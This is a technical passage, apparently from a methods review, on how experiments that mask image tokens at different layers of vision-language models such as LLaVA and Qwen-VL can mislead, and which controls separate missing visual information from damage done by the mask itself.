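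A flat stretch alone doesn't show whether a prior is responsible. Shi and colleagues split CV-Bench, a benchmark of counting and spatial questions, into its four tasks for Qwen2.5-VL. As they removed the image from more layers, scores on counting and depth fell towards chance, while scores on distance and relation held up. They attribute the stable scores to language priors and statistical biases in the distance and relation questions. But scores would also stay high if image information had already reached the text tokens in the early layers. The run with the image masked from layer 1 distinguishes these explanations. If the score stays high in that run, the model didn't need the image, and if it falls, the necessary information had reached the text tokens in the first layers.

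### Visual questions that need only part of the picture

A model may need the image to answer a question, but only a small fraction of the image tokens. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted image tokens before they entered the language model and measured accuracy on POPE, a widely used test of object hallucination. Deleting 75% of the tokens lowered accuracy by only about 3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B. Two larger models were slightly more accurate with 25% of the tokens deleted than with all of them.

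They offer three possible reasons: the tokens repeat one another, POPE needs only coarse visual information, or the models can answer from regularities in language. Their other experiments suggest that language regularities alone don't explain the result. When given an entirely black image, six of their seven models scored 50 or 51% on POPE, about what guessing would give, and the seventh scored 57%.

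Redundancy probably explains much of the result. When Lan and colleagues blackened three quarters of the picture itself, LLaVA's score fell from 94% to 76%. Random deletion leaves about one token in four in every part of the image, and the encoder has already mixed information between patches, as they point out. Blackening removes whole regions before any mixing. The 3% figure is therefore weak evidence about depth, and it doesn't show that the remaining tokens are unnecessary.

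There is also good evidence that coarse information is often enough. LLaVA answered "yes" to 97% of questions about objects that were in the picture. The rate fell to 87% when Lan and colleagues blackened the object's pixels, which leaves an outline that may reveal the object, and to 71% when they blackened the whole box around it. When they replaced the object with an unrelated one, LLaVA still answered "yes" in 63% of cases. The surrounding scene may be enough to prompt that answer, as when a model reports a baseball glove because the picture shows a baseball field.

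On POPE, LLaVA recovers almost all of the image's benefit by $k=16$, but the information that reached the text by then may be the type of scene as much as the object itself. Integration will tend to appear earlier on a benchmark that rewards recognizing the general scene than on one that requires a specific detail.

Blackening the object also reduced the model's confidence. On 149 questions whose correct answer was "yes", it lowered the average log-odds of "yes" over "no" from 4.56 to 2.20, although the mean probability of "yes" was still 0.77. Accuracy would miss most of this change, but the divergence measures described earlier would register it.

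The permitted answers also affect the results. With heavy noise mixed into the images, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 60% on POPE. When Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an option, the model chose it 81% of the time and accuracy fell to 15%. LLaVA never chose "unknown", even without an image. Sweeps with different answer options are therefore not comparable, even if they use the same images and questions.

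### Keeping the questions that need the image

The simplest way to reduce the influence of the prior is to keep only the questions that the model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. A looser rule keeps every question whose top answer changes when the image is removed, including those where the image misleads the model.

This filter biases the result. The score on the selected questions must be 0% at $k=1$ and 100% at $k=L+1$, because the filter keeps only questions answered wrong with the full mask and right without it. Suppose the image contributed nothing to MMMU, but masking disturbed 150 borderline answers. By chance, about 75 would be wrong with the mask and right without it. A sweep on those 75 would rise from 0% to 100% and appear to locate a transfer of visual information, even though none occurred.

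It helps to count the switches in the other direction as well. Finding 75 each way is a warning, while 75 and 5 is good evidence that the image helps. It also helps to select questions with one version of the prompt and measure with another, for example by rewording the question or reordering the options. Questions that passed the filter by luck will then often fail at the ends of the second curve, which shows how many there were.

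The filter can also select a single answer. In Lan and colleagues' tests, LLaVA and the three Qwen3-VL models answered "no" to every POPE question when the picture was black. Filtering POPE for such a model would keep only questions whose answer is "yes". Any mask that made the model more inclined to say "no" would then look like a loss of vision. It is better to report "yes" and "no" questions separately, or to include questions with more than two possible answers. (This habit also supports the earlier guess that Shi and colleagues' very low POPE scores are F1 scores.)

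Filtering separately for each model gives each one a different set of questions, so a difference between two curves may come from the questions rather than the models. It is better to compare models on the questions that pass for every model, and to report how many questions each one lost. This shared set will lean towards questions that the weakest model can answer. Showing the curve for the full benchmark next to the filtered one lets readers judge how much the filter matters.

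### Pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute

Using pairs of pictures controls for the prior without discarding the questions the model can answer from the prior alone. For example, picture $A$ shows a yellow shirt, picture $B$ is identical except that the shirt is green, and the model is asked for the shirt's colour in each. Without the image, the model receives the same input both times and has to give the same answer, so it can't get both right. If a pair counts only when both answers are correct, the score at $k=1$ is exactly zero. The two pictures need to be the same size so that they produce the same number of image tokens.

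The corresponding measure for probabilities is the average advantage of the right colour over the other:

$$G(k) = \tfrac12\left[\ln\frac{p_k(\text{yellow}\mid A)}{p_k(\text{green}\mid A)} + \ln\frac{p_k(\text{green}\mid B)}{p_k(\text{yellow}\mid B)}\right]$$

Suppose the language prior favours yellow by 2 nats and the image adds 3 nats to whichever colour is correct. Yellow then leads by 5 on picture $A$ and green leads by 1 on picture $B$, so $G$ is 3, which is the image's contribution without the prior. With the image masked throughout, yellow leads by 2 on both pictures and $G$ is 0. If the test had used only picture $A$, the model would have answered "yellow" at every cut layer and the accuracy curve would have been flat.

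Some side effects of the mask also cancel, though damage that weakens both answers does not. For example, if the mask makes the model more likely to answer "green" regardless of the image, the first term falls by as much as the second rises.

Shi and colleagues built pairs of this kind for their swapping experiment: different words on a blank canvas, the same object in different places, and computer-generated scenes with different numbers of an object. Their recognition pairs are less strict because they pair a photograph with a blank canvas, which changes everything in the picture.

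Generated pictures are easy to control but simpler than photographs, so the plateau may start at a different layer. Edited photographs are more realistic, but many have to be discarded. Lan and colleagues kept a picture only if the question named one object, software could find and outline it, the replacement looked right, and a person had checked the result. This left 117 pictures, which probably overrepresent large, clearly visible objects. Testing both kinds of picture shows whether the layer where the plateau starts depends on how simple the scene is.

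Pairs should also cover several attributes, with a separate curve for each. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's overall CV-Bench score fell from 72.9 to 56.4 when the image was missing from the last 16 of 36 layers, but that score averages tasks that collapsed with tasks that held up.

### Swapping the order of image and question

When the image comes first, as is usual, the question tokens can collect visual information over many layers. If the question comes first, its tokens can't attend to the image, though the image tokens can attend to the question. Only the tokens that follow the image can then collect visual information from it, and there may be only a few of them, such as those that open the model's turn.

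When the question comes before the image, the image tokens can help process it, for example by marking the region it mentions. If the final positions depend on that result, masking the image tokens should become harmless only at a later layer than with the usual order. A plateau that shifts in this way depends on the prompt's layout and is not a fixed property of the model's layers. The location is more general if the plateau stays at the same layer under both orders.

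Comparing the two curves requires first checking that the model answers about equally well in both orders without a mask. A model trained on only one order may do badly with the other because it is unfamiliar. Repeating the question after the image is a useful intermediate case because the image tokens can attend to the first copy of the question, and the second copy can attend to the image.

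## Damage caused by the mask rather than by missing vision

A masked model can have all the visual information it needs and still answer wrongly because the mask has disturbed something else. In a sweep, these errors look the same as errors from lost vision. They can make the plateau start too late, or produce a dip that looks like a second reading of the image. Song and colleagues report such a dip near layer 29 of LLaVA-1.5, but it doesn't appear in Wang and colleagues' scores for the same model.

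### How a mask can do damage

In normal use, a vision-language model either can read the image at every layer or has no image at all. After a cut at layer 12, the text positions already contain some image information, but the remaining layers have no image tokens to read. This combination probably never occurred in training. Every onward mask has this problem, however carefully it removes the tokens, but the problem is smallest at $k=1$, where the input resembles plain text apart from the gap in the position numbers. This may be why LLaVA-1.5-7B scored higher on POPE with no image than with the image available only in the first four layers.

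Researchers who remove parts of text models have the same problem. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) disables attention heads and feed-forward networks by replacing their outputs with either zeros or their averages, and compares the results. All components read from and write to the same hidden state, so zeroing an irrelevant one can give later, relevant ones an input they can't handle. Averages are less likely to do so. In the experiments, zeroing was so disruptive that the reduced model needed more components to perform well. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, adds that breaking a behaviour by pushing the model outside its usual range of states doesn't help find the components responsible for it.

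A fine-tuning experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues suggests that unfamiliar states can cause much of the loss in accuracy. They replaced image computation with averages in some early and late layers of LLaVA-v1.6-7B, then trained very small adapters on 100 examples per benchmark with the replacement still active. At their 3% tolerance, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 58.9% on TextVQA, close to the unmodified model's 60.1%, and from 50.6% to 62.8% on CV-Bench, above the unmodified model's 59.8%. Because the training was so limited, it probably taught the model to cope with the replacement, though the CV-Bench result suggests that the adapters also learned something about the task. Giving the unmodified model the same training would separate the two effects.

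A mask also redistributes attention. If the image positions hold a share $A$ of a text token's attention, key-value removal raises each remaining weight to

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-A}$$

Each remaining weight grows by 11% when $A = 0.1$, roughly what Wang and colleagues measured in the late layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and doubles when $A = 0.5$. Zeroing instead shrinks the text's share, as calculated earlier.

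Redistributing attention can by itself stop a model from answering. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took part of the attention that LLaVA-1.5-7B gives to attention sinks and moved it to the other image tokens. Doing this only in heads that already focused on the image raised accuracy on POPE from 84.8% to 85.9%. When they did it in every head, the model could no longer produce answers and scored 0.0 on all three benchmarks they tried, although they had removed nothing from the image. When they moved the same attention to text tokens instead, again only in the image-focused heads, the MME score hardly changed but POPE accuracy fell to 70.0%, a drop that would have looked like lost vision in a masking sweep.

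### Whether the missing tokens were attention sinks

Some image tokens are themselves attention sinks, so masking the image removes them too. Kang and colleagues identify them by unusually large values in a few fixed dimensions of the hidden state. For models built on LLaMA-2-7B, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are dimensions 1415 and 2533, and the test is

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\,2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\sum_{m=1}^{D} x_m^2}} \;\ge\; 20$$

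where $D$ is the length of the hidden state. The token that marks the beginning of the text, the best-known sink in language models, has its large values in the same dimensions. Visual sinks mostly lie in the background of the picture and attract attention whatever word the model is processing.

Losing the visual sinks seems to do little harm in LLaVA-1.5. Kang and colleagues blocked the text from attending to them and performance barely changed, whereas blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens caused a clear drop. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, deleted the sinks before the first layer, and the average over four groups of benchmarks stayed at 52.7. Attention that had gone to the deleted sinks moved to sinks in the system prompt. Those text sinks also remain under key-value removal. The softmax scales up the remaining weights in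 proportion, so the text sinks take most of the freed attention in heads that already relied on them.

Lost sinks are therefore an unlikely cause of large losses in LLaVA-1.5, at least under key-value removal. The evidence is weaker for a cut in the middle of the network, because Fan and colleagues deleted the tokens at the input, so every layer ran without them. A cut at layer 16 removes them after fifteen layers have run with them. With a different prompt, a model might also have no strong text sink.

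Fan and colleagues also found that about 30% of LLaVA's image tokens are "dead", meaning they look much the same in every picture and receive little attention. Deleting them raised the average from 52.7 to 53.7, while deleting the same number of other image tokens lowered it to 50.1. LLaVA has 576 image tokens, so the model can lose about 170 keys without harm if they carry no content.

Shifted position numbers are the easiest kind of damage to detect. If deletion and key-value removal give results that differ by more than rounding error, the first thing to check is whether the software renumbered the tokens.

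### Scores below chance

A model disturbed by the mask may stop answering in the required form, for example by repeating the question or writing something unrelated when asked for "yes" or "no". If the scoring counts every such answer as wrong, accuracy can fall below the level of guessing. The 0.0 that Kang and colleagues recorded on POPE must have come from such answers, because half of POPE's correct answers are "yes" and a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

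Some of Wang and colleagues' POPE scores are also well below 50. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, these are the scores at the earliest cuts, with the three subsets shown separately:

| Cut layer k | Adversarial | Popular | Random | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no image) | 53.13 | 51.57 | 59.60 | 54.77 |
| 2 | 40.43 | 27.70 | 50.97 | 39.70 |
| 3 | 49.83 | 49.20 | 51.27 | 50.10 |
| 4 | 45.37 | 39.70 | 61.17 | 48.75 |
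| 5 | 36.80 | 27.13 | 53.67 | 39.20 |

Each subset has 3,000 questions, so guessing would give 50%, with a 95% range of about ±1.8 points. A score of 27.13 is far below that range. The average at $k=5$ corresponds to a recovered share of −47%.

Malformed answers could explain the average accuracy but not the differences between the subsets. If 22% of the answers at $k=5$ were malformed and the rest were guesses, accuracy would be 39%. The popular subset's accuracy would require 46% malformed answers. The random subset's 53.67% is above the 50% expected from guessing, and malformed answers could only lower that rate.

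The differences fit better with the masked model answering from the object's name, and it may be saying "yes" to common objects like a chair and "no" to rarer ones. This would lower accuracy more on the popular subset, which asks about absent objects that are common across the whole dataset, than on the random subset, which uses any absent object. If questions about present objects score the same in both subsets, the 26.5-point gap comes entirely from the half of the questions about absent objects, where accuracy must differ by 53 points.

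Qwen3-VL-8B shows the same pattern without any image. At $k=1$ it scores 33.49 on the popular subset and 67.13 on the random one, averaging 49.05. Most of its answers on the random subset must have been well-formed, because at least 67% were correct. A model can therefore have a strong preference based on object names and still answer in the correct format.

Both causes may affect Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Wang and colleagues used a shared evaluation library, lmms_eval, and don't report how many answers were neither "yes" nor "no". That count, together with the share of "yes" answers in each subset, would show how much each cause contributes.

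The rise from 39.70 at $k=2$ to 50.10 at $k=3$ more likely reflects a change in the model's answering pattern than visual information gained from access to the image at layer 2. At $k=3$ all three subsets are close to 50, which is what a model scores when it gives nearly the same answer to every question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores exactly 50.00 on every subset for the first three cuts, so it almost certainly gave one answer throughout.

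To catch malformed answers, the experimenter can add up the probabilities of all permitted answers at the first answer position, counting capitalised and lower-case versions together. If the total for "yes" and "no" falls from 99% to 40%, the mask has damaged the answer format. Comparing only those two probabilities then shows whether the model still prefers the right answer.

### The reported "review" at layer 29

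Song and colleagues masked image tokens by setting their features to zero, one layer at a time, in seven models. They measured accuracy on six datasets: VQAv2, GQA, TextVQA, OKVQA (questions that need outside knowledge), VizWiz (photographs taken by blind people) and DocVQA (scanned documents). Masking at shallow layers reduced accuracy sharply, most of all at a few layers they call fusion layers. From about layer 18 to 20 onward, masking made little difference, but in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-Next, InstructBLIP and VIP-LLaVA, accuracy fell again at a single deep layer, for example layer 29. They interpret this second drop as a sign that the model uses image information again before answering, which they call "review".

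They support this with attention measured in the unmasked models. For each layer, they take the distribution of attention over the image tokens and compute its Hellinger distance from that of the last layer:

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{j}\left(\sqrt{p_j}-\sqrt{q_j}\right)^2}$$

The distance between two layers' attention is 0 if they spread their attention identically and 1 if they attend to entirely different tokens. In LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-Next, this distance is large in the shallow layers, stays low for several deeper layers, then rises again at layer 29. In Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, which show no late drop in accuracy, it stays small after layer 24.

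How to interpret the accuracy drop depends on whether the zeros carry over to later layers. They do when the experimenter overwrites the hidden states themselves. In that case, masking at layer 25 leaves the text with access to the image in layers 1 to 24, and masking at layer 29 leaves it with access in layers 1 to 28. If accuracy is lower with masking at layer 29, missing information alone can't be the reason, because the text had access to the image for four more layers.

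The image could still be involved in one way. Layers 25 to 28 might write provisional information into the text positions, which layer 29 normally corrects by attending to the image again. A cut at layer 29 would then leave the error in place, while a cut at layer 25 would prevent the error. But key-value removal at layer 29 would also block the correction, so the dip should appear with that mask too.

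It doesn't on GQA, the one dataset that both groups used. Wang and colleagues' scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B around this layer are:

| Cut layer k | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 61.47 | 61.95 | 62.01 | 62.15 | 62.16 | 61.99 | 61.94 | 61.97 | 61.93 |

The score at $k=29$ is the highest in the paper's GQA sweep. A difference in layer numbering doesn't explain why the dip is missing, because the scores at the neighbouring cuts are also at or above the unmasked score. None of the paper's other benchmarks shows a separate drop at layer 29 either.

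If the zeros apply only to layer 29's attention and layer 30 receives the image tokens intact, the results at layers 25 and 29 no longer conflict, because each tests a different layer. The claim would then be that layer 29 needs access to the image even though layers 30 to 32 still have it. This, too, is hard to reconcile with the GQA scores, because the cut at $k=29$ removes the image from layers 29 to 32 without lowering them. For the claim to hold, layers 30 to 32 would have to harm performance when they have access to the image and layer 29 doesn't.

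Masking only one layer at a time would also weaken the conclusion about when fusion is complete. If masking any one layer after the twentieth is harmless, then no single late layer is indispensable, but the model might still need the visual information that text tokens receive in those layers, with each layer able to compensate for another.

The paper doesn't make clear whether Song and colleagues' mask persists through later layers or applies at only one. Just before describing the mask, they explain that each layer passes its hidden states to the next, which suggests that the zeros persist. But they treat each drop as a measure of how much that layer relies on the image, which fits a single-layer mask better. The separate drops at several fusion layers also look more like single-layer results, because a persistent mask should give a roughly rising curve if it only removes information. The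 paper gives no link to code that could settle the question.

Damage from the zeros themselves is a plausible explanation under either reading. The share of attention left on the text after zeroing depends on the text logits at that layer. In the earlier example with 40 text keys, it ranged from 6.5% to 91%. If layer 29 has unusually low text logits, zeroing will do more damage there than at layer 25, even if the model relies on the image equally at both layers.

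This could also explain why the dip appears in only some models. The four models that show it all exist in versions built on Vicuna, whose attention has no key biases. Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 have key biases, so a zeroed token affects the softmax differently. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but doing so would only require recording the text's share of attention at each masked layer.

The mask can't explain the attention distances, because they were measured in an unmasked model. Layer 29 of LLaVA seems to spread its attention over the image unusually, but this may reflect a shift to or from visual sinks, which attract attention without contributing much content. Song and colleagues themselves find that some image regions unrelated to the question receive high attention at nearly every layer. An unusual attention pattern could also make the layer more sensitive to zeroing.

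Two differences between the studies limit the comparison. The unmasked LLaVA scores 66.03 on GQA in Song and colleagues' evaluation and 61.93 in Wang and colleagues', so the scoring or the questions differed. Two of the datasets that only Song and colleagues used, TextVQA and DocVQA, require reading text, which can depend on the image until later layers. The model may therefore still be using the image in late layers on those datasets, even though the GQA results show no evidence of this.

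### Controls and their expected results

| Control | If only vision is missing | If the mask does damage |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need no picture, with an unrelated picture attached and masked | No change at any cut | Scores fall |
| Unrelated text in the image's place, with the same number of tokens, masked in the same way | No change at any cut | Scores fall |
| Mean vectors in place of the image tokens | Same loss as removal | Smaller loss than removal |
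| Another image's tokens | At least as much loss as removal | Removal breaks answers that survive the swap |
| Visual sinks left in place | Same curve as with all image tokens removed | Scores recover |
| Zeroing and key-value removal on the same questions | Same curve | Curves differ, or a dip appears in only one |

General-knowledge questions work well as the questions that need no picture, such as "What is the capital of France?" paired with a photograph of a kitchen. The model should answer most of them correctly without a mask. These questions are the most direct test of the dip at layer 29. If zeroing at layer 29 lowers accuracy on them too, the model wasn't reviewing the image.

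Filler text may attract much less attention than an image does, in which case masking it would disturb the softmax less. Reporting the share of attention that each mask removes makes the comparison fair. In a related comparison, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced computation at the text positions with averages and found broad damage at most depths. This shows that the method can detect a loss, but it doesn't control for side effects, because the text positions contain the question and produce the answer.

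Substituting mean vectors, swapping in another image's tokens and removing key-value entries all take away the details of the original image. The loss of those details can therefore explain at most the smallest drop in score among the three. If removal lowers the score by ten points at some cut and mean vectors lower it by two, at least eight of the ten points come from something other than the missing details. A large drop after a swap doesn't show that the missing details mattered, because the other image's tokens can also do harm by supplying wrong evidence.

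Swapping image tokens is a form of activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines as overwriting some activations with stored ones from a run on a different input. The paper lists "resample ablation" as another name for it. Its advantage is that the model has produced each inserted vector before, although the combination with the original text may still be unusual.

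Adding random noise to a token is a worse choice than replacing it with another real token. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares the two methods. One task gives the model a sentence with two names, one of them repeated, and the correct next word is the name that appears only once. Adding noise to the repeated name, three times as large as the normal variation between token embeddings, lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.481 to 0.129. Some of this drop may come from losing the name and some from an embedding that matches no word. Replacing the name with another one leaves an ordinary sentence and makes a specific wrong answer likely, so the experimenter can compare the logits of two names. The picture pairs from the previous section allow the same comparison between "yellow" and "green".

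### What the mean-activation study adds

For their layer analysis, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the outputs of seven matrix multiplications per layer with mean vectors at the image positions. Four were the query, key, value and output projections of attention, and three were in the feed-forward network. They averaged each output over the image tokens of 100 training examples, weighting each example equally so that large images didn't dominate. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B and two sizes of LLaVA-Next on POPE, ScienceQA and WhatsUp, a benchmark of spatial relations.

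The sweep ran in two directions, one extending the replacement upward from the first layer and the other extending it downward from the last. The replacement includes the keys and values, so text tokens in an affected layer receive only average content from the image positions. The downward sweep is therefore close to an onward mask. In the upward sweep, the unaffected layers above can still read the original picture, because the replacement doesn't erase it from the hidden states.

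Models tolerated the replacement in many early layers and many late ones, but not in between. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the sensitive range was roughly layers 15 to 22 in the numbering used here (14 to 21 counted from zero). This agrees well with the sweep by Wang and colleagues, where the same model recovers 95% of the image's benefit on POPE from $k=23$. One mask removes the image keys, while the other keeps an average key at every position. Their side effects therefore differ, and a shared artefact is unlikely to explain the POPE plateau. The sensitive range is approximate, though, and comes from several benchmarks with 100 validation questions each.

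The study also compared four replacements in the upward sweep: the mean, zeros, random noise, and the activation of one randomly chosen real token. The mean preserved accuracy best, even though the last option uses a real activation. Repeating that activation across the whole picture doesn't produce a realistic image either.

The same model shows how accuracy can change when visual information is lost but the answers remain usable. When Chowdhury and colleagues raised the tolerance from 3% to 5%, which extended the replacement to more layers, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's POPE accuracy fell from 85.8% to 52.6%. That is close to guessing, whereas key-value removal at $k=5$ lowered accuracy to 39.20%. The 5% setting is only one configuration, and it applies the replacement to both early and late layers, so the comparison doesn't prove that the 39.20% score was an artefact.

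A mean vector can be improved in two ways. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate mean for each token position, over 20,000 samples. For images, this would preserve the usual differences between, say, the top and the bottom of a picture, and avoid giving the model 576 identical tokens. The paper's main proposal goes further and trains the replacement so that it disturbs the model as little as possible. Adapted to a cut at layer $k$, the replacement would be

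$$\hat a^{k} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\!\left(P\,\|\,Q_{a}^{(k)}\right)\right]$$

where $Q_a^{(k)}$ is the output with the constant vectors $a$ at the image positions from layer $k$ on, and the average runs over many images and questions. Because the constants are the same for every picture, they can't supply what a particular picture shows. If the training has worked, the divergence that remains is what no constant replacement could avoid, so it is the best available estimate of the loss from missing vision.

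The method requires training a new set of vectors for every cut layer, which takes a lot of compute for a full sweep but is manageable for a few disputed layers. Training can also bias the vectors toward common answers, such as "no" on a dataset where most answers are "no". The experimenter should train them on different questions from the ones used for measurement, and apply the same kind of trained replacement at $k=1$ so that the no-image baseline includes any such bias.

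## Finding the layers and routes that matter with narrower masks

A sweep that passes these controls still doesn't show whether a single layer supplied the decisive visual information or many layers each supplied a little. It also doesn't show whether the information reached the answer position directly from the image tokens or through the question tokens. Masks that block fewer layers or fewer connections can help answer both questions.

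Suppose the language prior favours the wrong colour by 7.5 nats. In model A, reading the image adds 1 nat to the right colour at each of ten layers. In model B, layer 8 adds all 10 nats. Under onward masking, both models answer wrongly up to $k=8$ and correctly from $k=9$, so their accuracy curves are identical. Blocking the image at layer 8 alone separates them. Model A keeps 9 nats and still answers correctly, while model B loses everything. (Plotting log-probabilities would also separate them, because model A's curve would be a straight line.)

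### Choosing the layers and the connections

A narrower mask has three settings: the layers $B$ where it applies, the positions $T$ that lose access, and the positions $S$ that they can no longer read. It adds this to the attention logit of position $i$ for position $j$ at layer $\ell$:

$$M^{\ell}_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } \ell \in B,\ i \in T \text{ and } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

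| Mask | Blocked layers B | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Onward | k to L | Whether reading up to layer k − 1 is enough |
| Single-layer | ℓ | Whether the model can do without this one layer |
| Sliding window | ℓ − r to ℓ + r, for every ℓ | Whether it can do without this group of neighbours |
| Early layers only | 1 to m | Whether reading can start after layer m |
| Access band | all except a to b | Whether these layers are enough by themselves |

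Each can apply to all text positions or to one route, such as the question tokens' access to the image. A knockout between chosen token groups is a mask with a narrower $T$ or $S$.

The two groups are easy to swap. Zhang and colleagues' mask formula reverses the indices relative to their own causal mask. Read literally, it stops image tokens from attending to the question, which causal order already prevents. Their text describes the correct operation, and Kaduri and colleagues' formula has the right order. Code with the groups swapped would have no effect at any layer, so the result would look the same as if the model didn't need the route. Blocking all text positions from attending to the image at every layer can reveal this error, because the result should match the sweep at $k=1$.

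### Redundant routes

In the three-layer toy model, suppose the question token copies "red" from the image at layer 2, and the last position reads both the question token and the image at layer 3.

| Blocked route | What the last position still receives | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | "red" from both | red |
| Image to question token | "red" from the image | red |
| Image to last position | "red" from the question token | red |
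| Both | nothing about colour | blue |

Someone who blocked one route at a time would conclude that neither matters. The solution is to block them together as well and compute

$$I = D(\text{both}) - D(\text{first}) - D(\text{second})$$

where $D$ is the damage from each mask. If $I$ is positive, each route can at least partly replace the other. A negative $I$ can mean that the answer needs both, since blocking either one then does nearly all the damage.

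The choice of measure matters here too. In model A above, each layer adds one nat to the log-odds, and none replaces another. The drop in log-odds from blocking three layers is therefore exactly the sum of the drops from blocking each one alone, so $I$ is zero. Measured by accuracy, the same layers look redundant, because blocking any one leaves accuracy intact but blocking any three makes the answer wrong.

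Layers can be redundant in the same way, which may be why Shi and colleagues found that removing the image at one layer often changed too little to interpret. A sliding window reduces this problem by blocking neighbouring layers together, but it makes the location less precise. With a nine-layer window, an effect that comes entirely from layer 20 appears at every window centre from 16 to 24. Repeating the test with several window widths shows which drops are only as wide as the window.

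### Compensation after a mask

A second route may also start to matter only because of the mask. If a question token fails to get the colour at layer 10, its query at layer 11 may still retrieve it, whereas in the unmasked run the token would already have the colour by then.

Text models compensate when researchers remove parts of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. When they did this at layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some later feed-forward networks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. For middle layers, these reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against treating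 a component as unimportant because removing it has little effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from several families of text models and compared each head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how far that logit fell. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete, varied widely from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

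Normalisation alone produced perhaps 30% of the repair. Removing a head's output tends to make the hidden state smaller, so the final normalisation scales up everything that remains. For one head that Rushing and Nanda examined, this happened on every token when they replaced the head's output with zeros, and on 91% of tokens when they replaced it with the head's output from other text. Normalisation could also soften the effect of any image mask, including an onward mask.

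Neighbouring layers seem to react to each other even without a mask. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of text models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous one added. The average cosine similarity between the two contributions was about −0.2, and the effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the network. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. So if a single-layer mask weakens what layer 10 adds, layer 11 may have less to cancel, and the final change will understate what layer 10 did.

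All three studies used text models, and the first two removed whole outputs rather than access to an image, so their percentages don't carry over to image masking in vision-language models. To tell repair from redundancy in a vision-language model, the experimenter can block the image at layer 10 and hold the attention outputs of the question positions in later layers at their unmasked values. This keeps any redundant information that layer 11 was already supplying, but removes any repair that later layers would have made in response to the block.

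### The two transfers in LLaVA

Zhang and colleagues' 2024 study is the best-known use of a sliding window on these models. They tested LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, a LLaVA-1.6, and a LLaVA-NeXT built on Llama 3. They used six types of question from GQA, about 920 of each, and analysed only those a model answered correctly. They blocked one route at a time in a window of nine layers and measured the change in the answer's probability as a percentage of its unmasked value.

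Their main results are for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has 40 layers. The layer numbers here follow the paper and count from zero.

| Route blocked | Window centre with the largest effect | Fall in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | 0 to 4 | about 60% on average |
| Image to question, second drop | around 10 | about 21% for four question types, less for the other two |
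| Question to last position | middle layers | up to about 30%, depending on the question type |
| Image to last position | none | negligible, apart from a slight effect on open attribute questions |

They then split the image tokens using GQA's boxes around the objects in a question. Blocking the tokens outside the boxes accounted for most of the first drop, and blocking those inside accounted for most of the second. They conclude from this that general image content moves first and content about the relevant objects moves later.

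The evidence for the second transfer is stronger. The tokens inside the boxes are usually a minority, so a large effect from blocking them is hard to attribute to the number of tokens blocked. The first drop may have little to do with what the blocked tokens contain, because blocking everything outside the boxes usually removes most of the image tokens, and a lot of attention with them. Blocking the same number of tokens at random would be a useful control.

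The window may also make the first drop look wider than it is. A nine-layer window centred on layer 4 covers layers 0 to 8, and one centred on layer 5 covers layers 1 to 9, so only windows centred on layers 0 to 4 include layer 0. A problem confined to layer 0 would therefore produce a drop of this width.

### What the first layers need from the image

Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report evidence of such a problem in *VisiPruner*. They argue that text tokens in the first layers need the image as somewhere to put their attention, not for its content. (This is a different group from the Fan and colleagues who deleted visual sinks.) Blocking the text's access to the image in layer 1 alone lowered the average score across four benchmarks and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 from 72.6 to 65.2. Blocking it in layers 2 to 7, where system-prompt tokens could absorb the attention instead, lowered the average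 only to 72.1.

Their main control is attention merging. It adds up all the attention that a text token gives to the image and puts the total on one image token, $m$:

$$\alpha'_{im} = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}} \alpha_{ij}, \qquad \alpha'_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ for the other } j \in \mathcal{I}$$

The text then keeps its usual share of attention, but nearly all the image's content is gone. These are the GQA scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scores 61.95 without a mask:

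| Layers without normal access | Image blocked | Attention merged into one token |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 57.41 | 61.98 |
| 1–7 | 57.18 | 61.51 |
| Middle layers | 51.73 | 49.42 |

In the first layers, merging recovers almost the whole loss, and it hardly matters which image token receives the attention. In the middle layers, merging slightly increases the loss. So the early loss comes mostly from disturbed attention, and the middle loss mostly from missing content. This might also explain why Yin and colleagues found that blocking the image in the first five layers did the most damage. It would then resolve the apparent conflict with Palacios and colleagues, whose models did well without the image in the first six layers.

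Fan and colleagues' stronger claim, that the early layers transfer no meaningful visual content, is overstated for three reasons.

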